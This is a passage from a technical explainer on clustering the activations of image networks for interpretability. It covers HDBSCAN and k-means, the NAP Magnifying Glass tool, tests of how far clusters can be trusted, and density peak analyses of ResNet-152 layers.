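where $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$ is the density at which the cluster split off and $\lambda_x$ is the density at which point $x$ leaves it. A cluster scores highly if it has many members and they stay together for a long time as the threshold rises. Six of P's images stay from 0.10 to 0.33 and contribute 1.4 in total. Image 11 leaves at 0.20 and adds 0.1, so P scores 1.5. R and S score 3 × (0.50 − 0.33) = 0.5 each, and Q scores 1.2.

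By default, HDBSCAN selects the set of non-overlapping clusters with the largest total stability. It starts at the ends of the tree and works upwards, replacing smaller clusters with the larger one that contains them whenever the larger one's stability exceeds their total. P has a stability of 1.5, while R and S total only 1.0, so the selected clusters are P and Q. Image 42 belongs to neither and remains unassigned. The software labels such points −1, meaning noise.

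This default is called "excess of mass", a term from statistics. If density is the height of a landscape, P is a hill with two summits. Its excess of mass is the volume of the hill between the level at which it separates from Q and the level of the dip between its summits.

### Leaves instead of larger clusters

Bäuerle and colleagues replaced the default with leaf selection, another option in the package. It always selects the leaves of the condensed tree, which are the clusters that never split again. In the landscape, each summit is its own cluster. For the eleven images, leaf selection returns Q, R and S, with three members each.

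They made this choice because the default gave coarse groups that were hard to interpret by eye. The hdbscan documentation describes the same problem. Excess of mass tends to pick one or two large clusters and a few small extra ones, and the documentation recommends leaves to users who want small, uniform groups.

Leaf selection leaves more images unassigned. Image 11 belongs to P but drops out before P splits into R and S, so leaf selection treats it as noise, like image 42. *Cluster selection strategies*, a guide to the related software package fast-plscan, warns that this method often leaves most points unassigned when users allow small clusters. When Tuononen and colleagues repeated the 2022 procedure on a ResNet-50, it left between 73% and 95% of the images unassigned.

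The two settings also affect how many images the program assigns to clusters. A larger $k$ raises the core distances and restricts clusters to denser regions, while $m$ sets the minimum cluster size. The package sets $k$ equal to $m$ by default, so users who change only $m$ can change both by accident. The hdbscan documentation gives an example with images of handwritten digits, each a list of 64 numbers. Raising $m$ from 15 to 60, and $k$ with it, left only two clusters and labelled most of the digits as noise. Returning $k$ to 15 while keeping $m$ at 60 gave nearly the original clustering, without some of the smaller clusters. Bäuerle and colleagues left both settings at the default of five, which they found to work well for all their networks.

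By default, the package also never returns the whole collection as one cluster. A researcher who suspects that a layer's activations form a single cluster has to turn on an option that allows this.

HDBSCAN requires only that a chain of short links connects the members of a cluster, so they need not all be alike. For example, image 11 in cluster P is at a distance of 11 from image 0 in the same cluster, but only 10 from image 21 in cluster Q. A long, curved cloud of images can therefore form one cluster whose two ends look quite different. Choosing leaves makes this less likely, since the clusters are usually smaller. The package describes a cluster by a list of typical members rather than one central point, because the central point of a curved cloud might lie where there are no images.

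### Ranking and viewing the clusters

A layer can have hundreds of clusters, so Bäuerle and colleagues sort them by persistence and show the most stable ones first. hdbscan's *API Reference* defines persistence as a score from 0, for a cluster that breaks up as soon as it forms, to 1, for a cluster that stays together at every distance.

They also rank the images within each cluster by persistence. The package provides a suitable measure, membership strength, which it derives from the density at which an image drops out of its cluster. If we divide each image's $\lambda_x$ by the largest in the cluster, image 11 has a strength of 0.2 / 0.33 = 0.6 in cluster P, and the other six images have a strength of 1. Unassigned images have a strength of 0.

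Both rankings measure density, not how easily people can name what the images share. The images that stay grouped longest come first, so a short preview can make a cluster look more uniform than it is.

The viewing tool, the NAP Magnifying Glass, runs in a web browser and has three views. The overview lists the clusters of one layer, with a few representative images for each and charts of the images' labels or the network's predictions. Users can filter the list, for instance to see only clusters with images labelled "tench".

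The comparison view lets users place clusters side by side, including clusters from different layers or networks. For each cluster, it shows every image and an activation profile, which gives the average, quartiles, and lower and upper bounds of each unit's activation. In a network's last layer, the profile shows which other labels the network nearly assigned.

In the image view, a user selects an image and sees all the clusters that contain it, from the earliest layer to the latest. No cluster appears for a layer in which the image was not assigned to one. Throughout the tool, an icon marks misclassified images so that users can notice when many of them are in the same cluster.

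### K-means and the cost of clustering

The whole procedure took Bäuerle and colleagues minutes for the small networks and about an hour per layer for the large ones. At that rate, the sixteen blocks of a ResNet-50 would take most of a day, even with only 1% of the training images.

Density-based clustering takes much more computation as the number of images grows. In its simplest form, HDBSCAN compares every image with every other, which means about 72 million pairs for the 12,000 images and about 720 billion for all 1.2 million training images. McInnes and Healy's version avoids most of these comparisons, and in their tests its running time grew about as slowly as DBSCAN's. But methods of this kind search for neighbours with an index, and the hdbscan documentation recommends a common type of index only for data with few dimensions. Activation vectors often have hundreds or thousands of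 dimensions, so the speedup may be much smaller for them.

K-means avoids comparing images with one another. The user chooses the number of clusters, $K$, and the program places $K$ centres among the points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

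$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $C_j$ is the set of points assigned to centre $j$ and $\mu_j$ is their average. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, part of the guide to a software library for machine learning, calls this sum the inertia. For 1.2 million images and 100 centres, one round of assignments takes 120 million distance calculations, a tiny fraction of 720 billion.

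Each round lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, but the program may stop at a poor arrangement if the first centres were badly placed. Kroeger and Bindschaedler therefore ran it ten times per layer from different starting points. They chose the first centres with k-means++, which tends to spread them out.

For the eleven images from before, the smallest possible sum gives these groups:

| $K$ | Groups |
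|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 11 / 21, 22, 23, 42 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 11 / 21, 22, 23 / 42 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 / 5, 6, 7, 11 / 21, 22, 23 / 42 |

K-means puts every image in a cluster, even one that is far from all the others. With two clusters, image 42 joins 21, 22 and 23 and pulls their centre to 27, where there is no image. With three, it forms its own cluster. McInnes and Healy distinguish clustering, which looks for natural groups and may leave points out, from partitioning, which assigns every point to a group. By this definition k-means is a partitioning method, and it returns $K$ groups even if the data contains none. They add that it implicitly assumes each cluster has a Gaussian distribution, roughly a rounded cloud that thins out from the centre, so it can split a long or curved group.

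Kroeger and Bindschaedler nevertheless chose k-means for their work on larger networks. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of images, and $K$ is its only setting. They report that DBSCAN, hierarchical clustering and spectral clustering took too much computing power at the scale of a vision transformer. K-means also assigns every image to a cluster at every layer, which they needed because they describe each image by its cluster path, the sequence of clusters it belongs to from layer to layer. New images are easy to add, since the program only has to find the nearest centre.

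The number of clusters is still unknown, which is why Bäuerle's group had rejected k-means. Kroeger and Bindschaedler try a range of values of $K$ for each layer and measure how well the cluster paths predict the network's own answers. They take the smallest $K$ beyond which the predictions hardly improve, because every extra cluster multiplies the number of possible paths. In their network that told cats from dogs by a coloured patch, they used two clusters in each of the first three layers they examined and three in the last, because one group of images there followed neither the red nor the blue pattern.

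For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the number of clusters, $K$, was 20 at each of three internal layers and 100 at the output layer. Even the output layer had only one cluster for every ten classes.

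## How far can a cluster be trusted to show a concept?

The procedure depends on choices about pooling, cluster size and probe images. If a cluster disappears when one of these changes, it may reflect that choice rather than the network. Even a cluster that survives every change may show nothing that the network learned, because its images may just have similar pixels, as pictures with white backgrounds do. Bäuerle and colleagues tested some of these choices. Most of the other evidence comes from closely related methods, often applied only to the last layers of a network.

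### Pooling and cluster size

Some ImageNet pictures show an object cut out on an artificial white background. An early layer of Inception V3, "mixed 1", groups these pictures, and Bäuerle and colleagues compared the groups that each version of pooling produced:

| Pooling | Where the white-background pictures went |
|---|---|
| Maximum | One cluster, mixed with pictures that merely contain white or bright areas |
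| Minimum and maximum | The same |
| Mean | Three clusters that differ slightly |
| Mean and standard deviation | Most of them in one cluster |

The result for the maximum makes sense, because a white shirt can activate a unit as strongly as a white backdrop. But the evidence comes from one concept at one layer, and the researchers judged the groups by eye.

The test also shows why the number of clusters is a poor measure of quality. Mean pooling produced many clusters throughout the study, and in this test it did so partly by splitting one concept into three.

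Bäuerle and colleagues tended to find the most stable clusters whichever pooling they used. They found few clusters without pooling, but most of those also appeared in the other versions. The clusters at the top of the viewing tool's list therefore probably depend less on pooling than those further down.

They report that raising the minimum cluster size above the default of five gives fewer, larger clusters, but they show no comparison. With 12,000 probe images, a cluster of five contains 0.04% of them, and it is easy to find something that five images have in common.

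Their article also does not report what share of the images HDBSCAN left unassigned. When Tuononen's group repeated the procedure on a ResNet-50, that share was at least 73%. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) compared several clustering methods on 26 image collections, using the final activations of networks trained on ImageNet. HDBSCAN often left about half the images unassigned, even though the study selected clusters by excess of mass, which usually assigns more images than leaf selection. So the clusters may describe only a minority of the probe images, and they don't show how the layer represents the others.

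Lowe and colleagues chose excess of mass over leaf selection because its clusters agreed better with the class labels for every network they tried. This doesn't refute the 2022 procedure's use of leaf selection. For example, splitting a cluster of dogs into brown and white dogs lowers the agreement with the label "dog", but both halves may be easier to name.

### Other probe images

Bäuerle and colleagues generally found more and finer clusters on a fully connected layer of their CIFAR-10 network as they added probe images. Training and test images gave similar numbers of clusters, and many of the clusters looked alike. For example, red trucks formed a cluster in both sets. But a cluster of night scenes appeared only with the training images.

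Chance can easily cause such a difference when a kind of picture is rare. If one picture in 3,000 shows a night scene, a sample of 10,000 contains about three, too few for a cluster of five. A sample of 50,000 contains about seventeen.

The clustering program uses only the activations of the probe images, so if those images include no night scenes, no cluster of night scenes can form. A missing cluster is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that different subsets of images can give different clusters. They don't think this harms a tool for exploration, since users can choose images to suit their question, for instance all from one class.

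The choice of probe images can greatly affect other explanation methods. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied several of these methods to a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes, using two image collections: 19,733 images from ADE20k and 10,103 from Pascal. When they labelled 123 of the network's units with the *Network Dissection* procedure, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. For example, one unit was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

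They also tested a method that uses labelled examples to learn a direction in activation space for each concept. They chose 32 concepts that the method could learn fairly well from either collection. The average cosine similarity between a concept's two directions was below 0.1, whereas it would be close to 1 if the choice of collection made no difference.

Some of this variation comes from the labels people had given the probe images, which clustering doesn't use. But Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that how often each concept occurs also matters, and that would affect clustering too. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, or roughly 1,200 pictures against 100. A density-based program could find clusters of several breeds in Pascal and perhaps none in ADE20k. The researchers recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data.

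### Which networks give good clusters

*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) varied the network and kept the clustering method fixed. It used BREEDS, a set of image collections that group ImageNet classes into broader superclasses. One of these collections, entity-13, has superclasses such as "bird", "furniture" and "garment". In the paper's version, each superclass contained four ImageNet classes.

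They trained networks to recognise only the superclasses. They took new images from each superclass, clustered their activations, and checked whether the clusters matched the four subclasses, whose labels the networks had never received. They used agglomerative clustering, which assigns every image to a cluster. It starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters.

To score the match, they used adjusted mutual information, or AMI. Lowe and colleagues, who use the same score, give its formula:

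$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V) = \frac{\mathrm{MI}(U,V) - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}(U,V)]}{\mathrm{mean}(H(U),H(V)) - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}(U,V)]}$$

Here $U$ is the set of true labels and $V$ the set of cluster assignments. The mutual information $\mathrm{MI}$ measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. $H$ measures the uncertainty in each set, and $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}]$ is the average mutual information for random groups. A perfect match scores 1 and random groups score about 0.

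Nguyen and Kornblith also report purity, the share of images that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. Purity can overstate how well clusters match subclasses. In a VGG-16 trained on entity-13, k-means reached a purity of 0.368. A single cluster containing every image would score 0.25, because there are four subclasses of equal size. If each subclass has 50 images, as in ImageNet's validation set, four equal random groups would score slightly over 0.3. The clusters therefore showed little of the subclass structure.

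When Nguyen and Kornblith shuffled the hierarchy so that each superclass became a random mixture of four unrelated classes, the subclasses became much easier to recover, especially near the end of the network. Their explanation is that a network can recognise several kinds of bird by features they share, but a sofa, a lizard, a lorry and a hat share hardly any features, so it has to learn to recognise each one separately. Clusters inside a class are therefore more likely to match its subclasses when those subclasses look very different from each other.

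In a comparison of architectures, a ResNet-50 gave better clusters than a vision transformer. The paper's summary describes the two as performing similarly, but in the entity-13 experiment the ResNet classified 92.2% of images correctly and the transformer 81.3%. The difference in clustering may therefore come from how well each network had learned the task. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, to VGG-16 improved the clusters in intermediate layers. The network's best score stayed the same but moved to an earlier layer.

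The loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, also mattered. Nguyen and Kornblith took ImageNet networks trained in nine ways and used each to cluster four other image collections. Networks trained to minimise squared error gave the worst clusters on all four. Softmax cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, gave worse clusters than some of the alternatives, although earlier research had found its activations the best of the nine for training simple classifiers on new tasks. So a layer can contain the information needed to distinguish two kinds of image without placing them in separate clusters.

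The effect of training length seems to vary between networks. *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) studied three methods that train a network without labels and reported that the clusters in CIFAR-100 images improved steadily during training. But in most of the networks that Nguyen and Kornblith trained on superclasses, the AMI of the layers fluctuated substantially.

Their most troubling result for anyone who interprets clusters is that retraining a network produced different clusters at most layers. They trained the same architecture three times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The AMI scores at each layer were very similar. They then compared the clusters themselves using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two clusterings agree on placing a pair of images together or apart, corrected for chance. Identical clusterings score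 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The scores were low for most layers, and the main exception was the last few layers of networks trained on the shuffled superclasses.

So three networks can be equally good at separating subclasses and still group the pictures differently. None of the groupings need be wrong, since pictures of balls can be sorted by sport, by colour or by whether someone is holding the ball. But a cluster found in one network may be specific to that training run. The test may also overstate how unstable HDBSCAN clusters are, because agglomerative clustering has to put doubtful images in some cluster, while HDBSCAN leaves many of them out. Bäuerle and colleagues compared clusters across different networks but did not retrain one network to see which of its clusters reappeared.

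### Pixels and untrained networks

Even a real cluster may not reflect something the network learned. Pictures of red trucks have similar colours before any network processes them, and an untrained network with random weights also turns similar pictures into similar activations. To show that a cluster comes from training, researchers need to show that it wouldn't appear if they clustered the raw pixels or an untrained network's activations.

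Bäuerle and colleagues report no such comparison, but Lowe and colleagues made both for whole collections of images. The table gives their average AMI over the clustering methods, in percent:

| Images | Raw pixels | Untrained ResNet-50 | Trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 4 | 57 |
| Flower species | 16 | 13 | 62 |
| Satellite images | 21 | 22 | 66 |
| Breast tumour tissue | 13 | 14 | 26 |
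| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 48 | 37 | 63 |
| MNIST digits | 54 | 37 | 71 |

The trained network here had learned ImageNet's classes from labelled pictures. For ImageNet photographs, training accounts for nearly all the agreement between clusters and labels. The last two rows don't fit Lowe and colleagues' claim that the results for pixels and untrained networks are negligible across all their collections. Raw pixels reached 54% on handwritten digits, three-quarters of the trained network's score.

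Bäuerle and colleagues found three clusters of upright and leaning 1s in an early layer. Digits that lean the same way share many dark pixels, so clustering the raw images or an untrained network's activations might give the same three groups. The clusters show that the layer's output varies with slant, but not that training contributed to this. The sulphur butterflies in a late layer of an ImageNet network are much harder to explain by shared pixels.

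Two more recent studies are consistent with the ImageNet result. *CLUBench* (2026) found that clustering the activations of pretrained networks beat clustering the pixels in the vast majority of cases, and that k-means on good activations often matched or surpassed specialised image-clustering systems. Some of its test collections, such as one of dog breeds, overlap with the networks' training data, which makes the task easier. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) compared network-based groupings of charts and other visualisations with human judgments. It repeated the comparison with random weights and attributes the method's success largely to training on ImageNet.

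Raw pixels are a weak control for pooled activations, though, because pixel values depend on where things are in the picture. A colour histogram, which counts how many pixels have each colour, ignores position, as pooling does. It would be a fairer control for clusters such as "red trucks" or "white backgrounds", particularly in early layers, but none of these studies includes one.

It would be convenient if tight clusters could be trusted without any of these checks. One measure of tightness is the silhouette score, which Lowe and colleagues define as

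$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the average distance from image $i$ to the other images in its cluster, $b_i$ is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster, and $N$ is the number of images. An image with an average distance of 2 to its own cluster and 6 to the next one contributes (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67.

In trained networks, collections with high silhouette scores also tended to have clusters that agreed with the labels. This relation was weak in untrained networks, so a user can't tell from the score whether training produced a cluster. Two other common measures, the Dunn and Davies–Bouldin indices, are less reliable even for trained networks. *Neighborhood Stability as a Measure of Nearest Neighbor Searchability* (2026) found that neither consistently predicted how well image clusters matched the labels. None of these studies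 tested the persistence score that the 2022 tool uses to rank its clusters.

Agreement with labels can miss a cluster that follows a real property nobody labelled. Lowe and colleagues clustered photographs of house numbers, labelled by the middle digit, and the trained networks reached an AMI score of at most 12%. On inspection, they found that the clusters followed the colour and font of the digits. A low AMI score can't show that a cluster is meaningless, so people have to look at the pictures.

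### What people see in the clusters

Bäuerle and colleagues sent eight machine-learning practitioners the image groups from four of their paper's figures, without the layer names or concept labels, and asked for a short title for each group. The titles largely agreed. For upright 1s, people wrote "straight line" or "straight one". For a series of groups leading to the sulphur butterfly, most chose titles about winged or flying animals, then butterflies, then yellow butterflies. The researchers used these titles to name the concepts in their figures.

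The paper describes the study as small and informal. The study shows that some clusters have a common property obvious enough that different people independently give them similar names. It can't show how many clusters are like this, because the ones it used came from figures meant to illustrate the method. A layer may have hundreds of clusters, and people might have agreed much less about a random sample of them.

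Participants also saw no groups of randomly chosen pictures for comparison. People are good at finding something in common, so several participants might well have titled a random handful of ImageNet photographs "animals". Participants also couldn't give a wrong answer. Someone who writes "winged animals" has described the pictures shown, but the title may also fit thousands of pictures outside the cluster.

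An intruder test avoids most of these problems. The researcher adds a picture from elsewhere to a group and asks people to find it. If the group has no visible common property, they can only guess. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) reports a similar test on a large scale. Participants saw ten pictures from a cluster and two new ones, only one of which came from the same cluster, and chose which of the two fitted better. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper's experiments had 25,829 participants in total.

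They tested clusters from two networks that had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels. For one of these, MoCo, they applied k-means to the network's activations with 3,000 clusters, which is close to the method in question here. They sorted the clusters by how well they matched ImageNet's classes and sampled ten from each range. Their measure is also called purity but differs from the one above:

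$$\Pi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 1000}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the cluster, a measure of how mixed they are. A cluster with one label scores 1. One with ten equally common labels scores 0.67, and one with a hundred scores 0.33.

Some of the results for MoCo, in percent of correct answers:

| Purity of the clusters | Other picture chosen at random | Other picture from the most similar cluster |
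|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

The middle column is strong evidence that clusters can have a property people recognise. ImageNet classes scored 99.0% on this test, and clusters with a purity between 0.5 and 0.8 did about as well, even though they mixed several classes. People could also see what the images in these clusters had in common when no ImageNet label described it. In the other network, for instance, beach volleyball and indoor volleyball formed separate clusters. Laina and colleagues sampled clusters from the whole range of purity above 0.3, so this result doesn't depend on picking attractive examples.

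People did much worse in the last column, where the alternative came from the most similar cluster. They were only moderately better than guessing and often disagreed with one another. Laina and colleagues think that using 3,000 clusters, three for every ImageNet class, probably split many concepts across several clusters. People can then recognise the concept but not tell its clusters apart.

The 2022 procedure may well do the same, since it uses leaf selection specifically to get small clusters. The three clusters of white backgrounds are an example. The label "white background" is probably a fair description of the pictures in any one of them, but it doesn't explain why the program separated those pictures from the ones in the other two.

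People may also name a cluster after the wrong part of its pictures. Lowe and colleagues tested this on altered photographs from nine broad classes. With a ResNet-50 trained on labelled images, the clusters reached an AMI of 70% when only the object was visible and 26% when only the background was. When objects were pasted onto new backgrounds, the AMI was 71% if the background came from another picture of the same class and 60% if it came from a random picture. So a viewer who names the object is usually naming what most affected the grouping, but the background also contributes.

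Laina and colleagues also tested names. They replaced the ten example pictures with a short human-written description and asked new participants which of the two pictures it fitted. For MoCo clusters with a purity above 0.4, participants chose correctly at least 95% of the time. In a few cases the description worked better than the pictures, because it named something that people had missed, such as "low quality photo". The eight practitioners' titles could be tested in the same way, with the second picture taken from the most similar cluster, to find out whether a title such as "yellow butterfly" distinguishes one cluster from its neighbours.

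## How do the clusters change from early layers to late ones?

Bäuerle and colleagues published examples from only a few clusters. In these, pictures in an early cluster tend to share something simple, such as a slant or a plain background, while pictures in a late cluster share a kind of object. Measurements on much larger sets of images broadly support this progression, but suggest that in some networks most of the change happens in the last few layers.

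### Following pictures through a network

The three clusters of upright and leaning 1s come from the first convolutional layer of an MNIST network. For CIFAR-10, Bäuerle and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They took a group of pictures that the network had labelled "dog" and found the clusters that contained them in earlier layers. In the first convolutional layer, many of the pictures belonged to a cluster of animals, and in the second, to a cluster of animal heads. In the final layer, they formed a cluster of dogs that also included a bird and a horse the network had misclassified.

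As one photograph of a moving van passed through a ResNet-50, it appeared first in a cluster of objects in nature, then in a cluster of vehicles, and finally in a cluster of correctly classified moving vans.

The names given to early clusters probably make them sound more advanced than they are. A unit in the first convolutional layer responds to a patch a few pixels wide, which is too small to show an animal. After pooling, the activation vector describes roughly how much of each colour and edge direction the picture contains. Bäuerle and colleagues describe the first CIFAR-10 cluster as "brown and white animals", but the colours are more likely than the animals to have produced it.

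Many images can't be followed this way because they belong to no cluster in the early layers. In Inception V3, some images were in clusters from the early layers onwards, while others joined a cluster only in the late layers.

### Fewer clusters in early layers

Bäuerle and colleagues generally got fewer clusters from early layers, and people found those clusters harder to interpret. The researchers suggest this is because early layers represent simple features that occur in many kinds of picture. A late layer might represent a dog with a few features such as grass, fur and a snout, and many other dog pictures would share all of them. In an early layer, two pictures of dogs may differ in their line segments, fur colour and background, so their activation vectors may not be close.

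This is plausible because if a layer recorded 20 simple features, each present or absent independently of the others, there would be about a million possible combinations, so few of the 12,000 probe images would share one. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest adding probe images with uniform colours and simple patterns, which might give more clusters in early layers and fewer in late ones. They did not test this.

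A different clustering method gave a similar result. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, each from four random starting points. They reduced each feature map to its mean, ran k-means on 15,000 training images with 2 to 15 clusters, and chose the number of clusters with the best Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of clusters with the distance between them. The best number of clusters was small in the early layers and reached ten, the number of classes, only in the final layers. It rose in the middle of the MNIST network and nearer the end of VGG-16.

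This is limited support for the 2022 observation. K-means with at least two clusters can't show that a layer has only one group, and the Davies–Bouldin index is not very reliable for image clusters. Potgieter and colleagues also left out the first five layers of VGG-16 because the results there varied too much between training runs. In the VGG-16 networks without batch normalisation, the best number of clusters decreased in the middle layers before rising again.

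### Measuring how neighbours change

The most detailed measurements come from Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*. They ran 90,000 ImageNet training images, 300 from each of 300 randomly chosen classes, through several trained ResNet and VGG networks and recorded the activations at many layers. Their main example is ResNet-152, which has 152 layers.

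For each image, they found the 30 images with the nearest activation vectors, using Euclidean distance. They then measured how much these lists of neighbours changed between two layers, which they call the neighbourhood overlap:

$$\text{overlap}(l,m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|B_l(i)\cap B_m(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $k$ is the number of neighbours, and $B_l(i)$ is the list of the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$ at layer $l$. The numerator is the number of images on the list at both layers. Suppose $k$ is 5 and an image's neighbours are A, B, C, D and E at one layer and A, C, F, G and H at another. Two of the five, A and C, are on both lists, so this image contributes 0.4 to the average.

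The same formula can compare a layer with the class labels. The second list then contains all the other images with the same label as image $i$, and the result, called the class overlap, is the average share of an image's neighbours that belong to its class. With random neighbours, the class overlap would be about 0.003, because only 299 of the other 89,999 images have the same label.

In ResNet-152, the class overlap was only 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 over the next nine layers, which make up the last three of the network's fifty blocks. So for most of the network's depth, an image's nearest neighbours mostly belonged to other classes.

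An image's neighbours changed throughout the network. The first layer replaced about 80% of them. After that, adjacent layers shared about 95% of neighbours, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half. But layer 142 shared only 55% of neighbours with the next layer.

Part of this drop may come from the architecture. Right after layer 142, the network shrinks its maps and increases the number of channels. Doimo and colleagues found that neighbours also changed considerably at earlier steps like this. But the class overlap stayed low after those steps, so shrinking the maps doesn't by itself bring images of one class together.

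The nine layers affected some images more than others. At layer 151, some images had neighbours almost entirely from their own class, while others still had very few neighbours from theirs. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, in which small ordered regions appear in a liquid before the rest of it freezes.

All the networks in the 2020 article showed the same late rise. The result held for a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, though the change was no longer clear with 300 neighbours. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a thesis completed in 2022, extended the comparison to ten networks, including two other convolutional designs, DenseNet and GoogLeNet. The rise tended to be more abrupt and closer to the output in deeper networks.

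### Finding and testing density peaks

Neighbourhood overlap shows whether nearby images have the same label, but not whether the images form separate groups. Doimo and colleagues therefore also used a four-step method to look for density peaks, regions of activation space where images lie closer together than in the surrounding space.

**Estimating the density.** For each image, the program measures the distance $r_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and calculates

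$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N\,\omega_d\, r_i^{\,d}}$$

where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The density is high if a small ball around the image already contains $k$ others. The number $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the activation vectors vary. Doimo reports that it is typically between 10 and 100, even when a layer has about 100,000 activations. With $d = 10$, an image whose neighbours are twice as far away has a density 1,024 times lower.

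An image is a peak if it has a higher density than all its $k$ neighbours and isn't on the neighbour list of any denser image.

The program links each remaining image to its nearest neighbour of higher density. Each chain of links ends at a peak, and all the images whose chains end at the same peak form a cluster. Unlike HDBSCAN, this method assigns every image to a cluster.

**Testing the peaks.** Small peaks can arise by chance, as a few more images happen to fall in one place than in another. The program therefore looks for the saddle point between two neighbouring peaks, which is the densest point on their border. In a landscape, it would be the pass between two summits. The program merges peak $\alpha$ with peak $\beta$ if

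$$\log\rho^{\alpha} - \log\rho^{\alpha,\beta} < 2Z\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{k(k+1)}}$$

where $\rho^{\alpha}$ is the density at the peak, $\rho^{\alpha,\beta}$ is the density at the saddle point, and $Z$ sets how strict the test is. With $k = 30$ and $Z = 1.6$, the value in Doimo's thesis, the right-hand side is about 1.16. A peak therefore has to be about 3.2 times as dense as the saddle point to remain separate. If a peak has a density of 10 and the saddle point 5, the program merges the two clusters. If the saddle point has a density of 2, it keeps them apart.

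### From light and dark to single classes

The table covers ResNet-152 from input to output, combining results from the 2020 article with more detailed figures from Doimo's thesis. The adjusted Rand index here measures how closely the peaks match the 300 classes.

| Layer | Class overlap | Adjusted Rand index | Main density peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | Near 0 | About 0 | Two, roughly light and dark images |
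| 34 | Near 0 | About 0 | One |
| 97 | Near 0 | About 0 | Two |
| 142 | 0.10 | About 0 | Two, mainly animals and mainly artefacts |
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 | Some groups of similar classes, such as cars or spiders |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 | More such groups and some single classes |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Peaks for many single classes |
| 152–153 | 0.83 at the output | 0.55–0.6 at the output | About one for each class |

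The division into light and dark images is of little use for classification, and it has disappeared by layer 34. Two new peaks appear at layer 97. At layer 142 they still contain 97% of the images, with animals more common in one and man-made objects more common in the other.

The two peaks match the division into animals and artefacts only loosely, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.22. If both groups and both peaks were of equal size, about 73% of the images would be in the expected peak. Doimo found a similar mixture in VGG-19, where one large cluster was 70% animals and the other was 57% objects.

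After layer 142, the large peaks break up. At layer 145, one peak contains beach wagons, convertibles and minivans, and another contains three fluffy dog breeds, the Samoyed, keeshond and chow. At layer 148 there are peaks for birds, ships and buildings, while iPods, piggy banks and beer bottles each already have their own. The class overlap at this layer is 0.5 but the adjusted Rand index is only 0.12, so images have begun to gather near others of their class before the classes form separate clusters.

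The adjusted Rand index against the division into animals and artefacts falls back to zero as the large peaks break up, but the network may still distinguish the two. The index penalises any grouping that separates two animals, so it also falls when a cluster of animals splits into one cluster for each species.

"About one peak for each class" is an approximation too. Doimo's thesis reports 229 peaks at the output in one analysis and 354 in another, for 300 classes. In the first analysis, after he removed ten small peaks, the most common class made up 89.9% of a peak on average. Some classes therefore share a peak. All these figures come from the network's training images, and the clusters might match the classes less well for new images.

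The peaks at the output preserve some of the hierarchy. Doimo and colleagues built a tree without using labels, by repeatedly joining the two peaks with the densest saddle point between them. Among the animals, the first branch separates mammals from the rest. Further branches correspond to dogs, reptiles, birds and insects, and similar dog breeds lie close together within their branch. The network's training labels contain no hierarchy, since every pair of classes is equally different, whether the pair is two breeds of dog or a beagle and a teapot.

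A similar change happened during training when Doimo trained a ResNet-152 from random weights and examined its output layer. After one pass through the training data, 90% of an image's neighbours were already in the same broad group as the image, either animals or objects. The number of peaks rose from 57 before training to 137 after two passes and 394 after ninety. The share of neighbours in the same class rose mostly in the first 13 passes, while the match between peaks and classes improved steadily until the end.

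### Hub images in the middle layers

At layer 34, which has only one density peak, a few images appear on very many neighbour lists. Each image's list has 30 neighbours, so an image appears on 30 lists on average. The most frequent image appeared on 75,663 of the 90,000 lists, and Doimo and colleagues report that the ten most frequent were in almost half of the lists.

They call these images hubs. Most show dots, blobs or other elementary shapes on an almost uniform background. To check this impression, they calculated the entropy of each image:

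$$S = -\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c}\sum_{v} p_{c,v}\log_2 p_{c,v}$$

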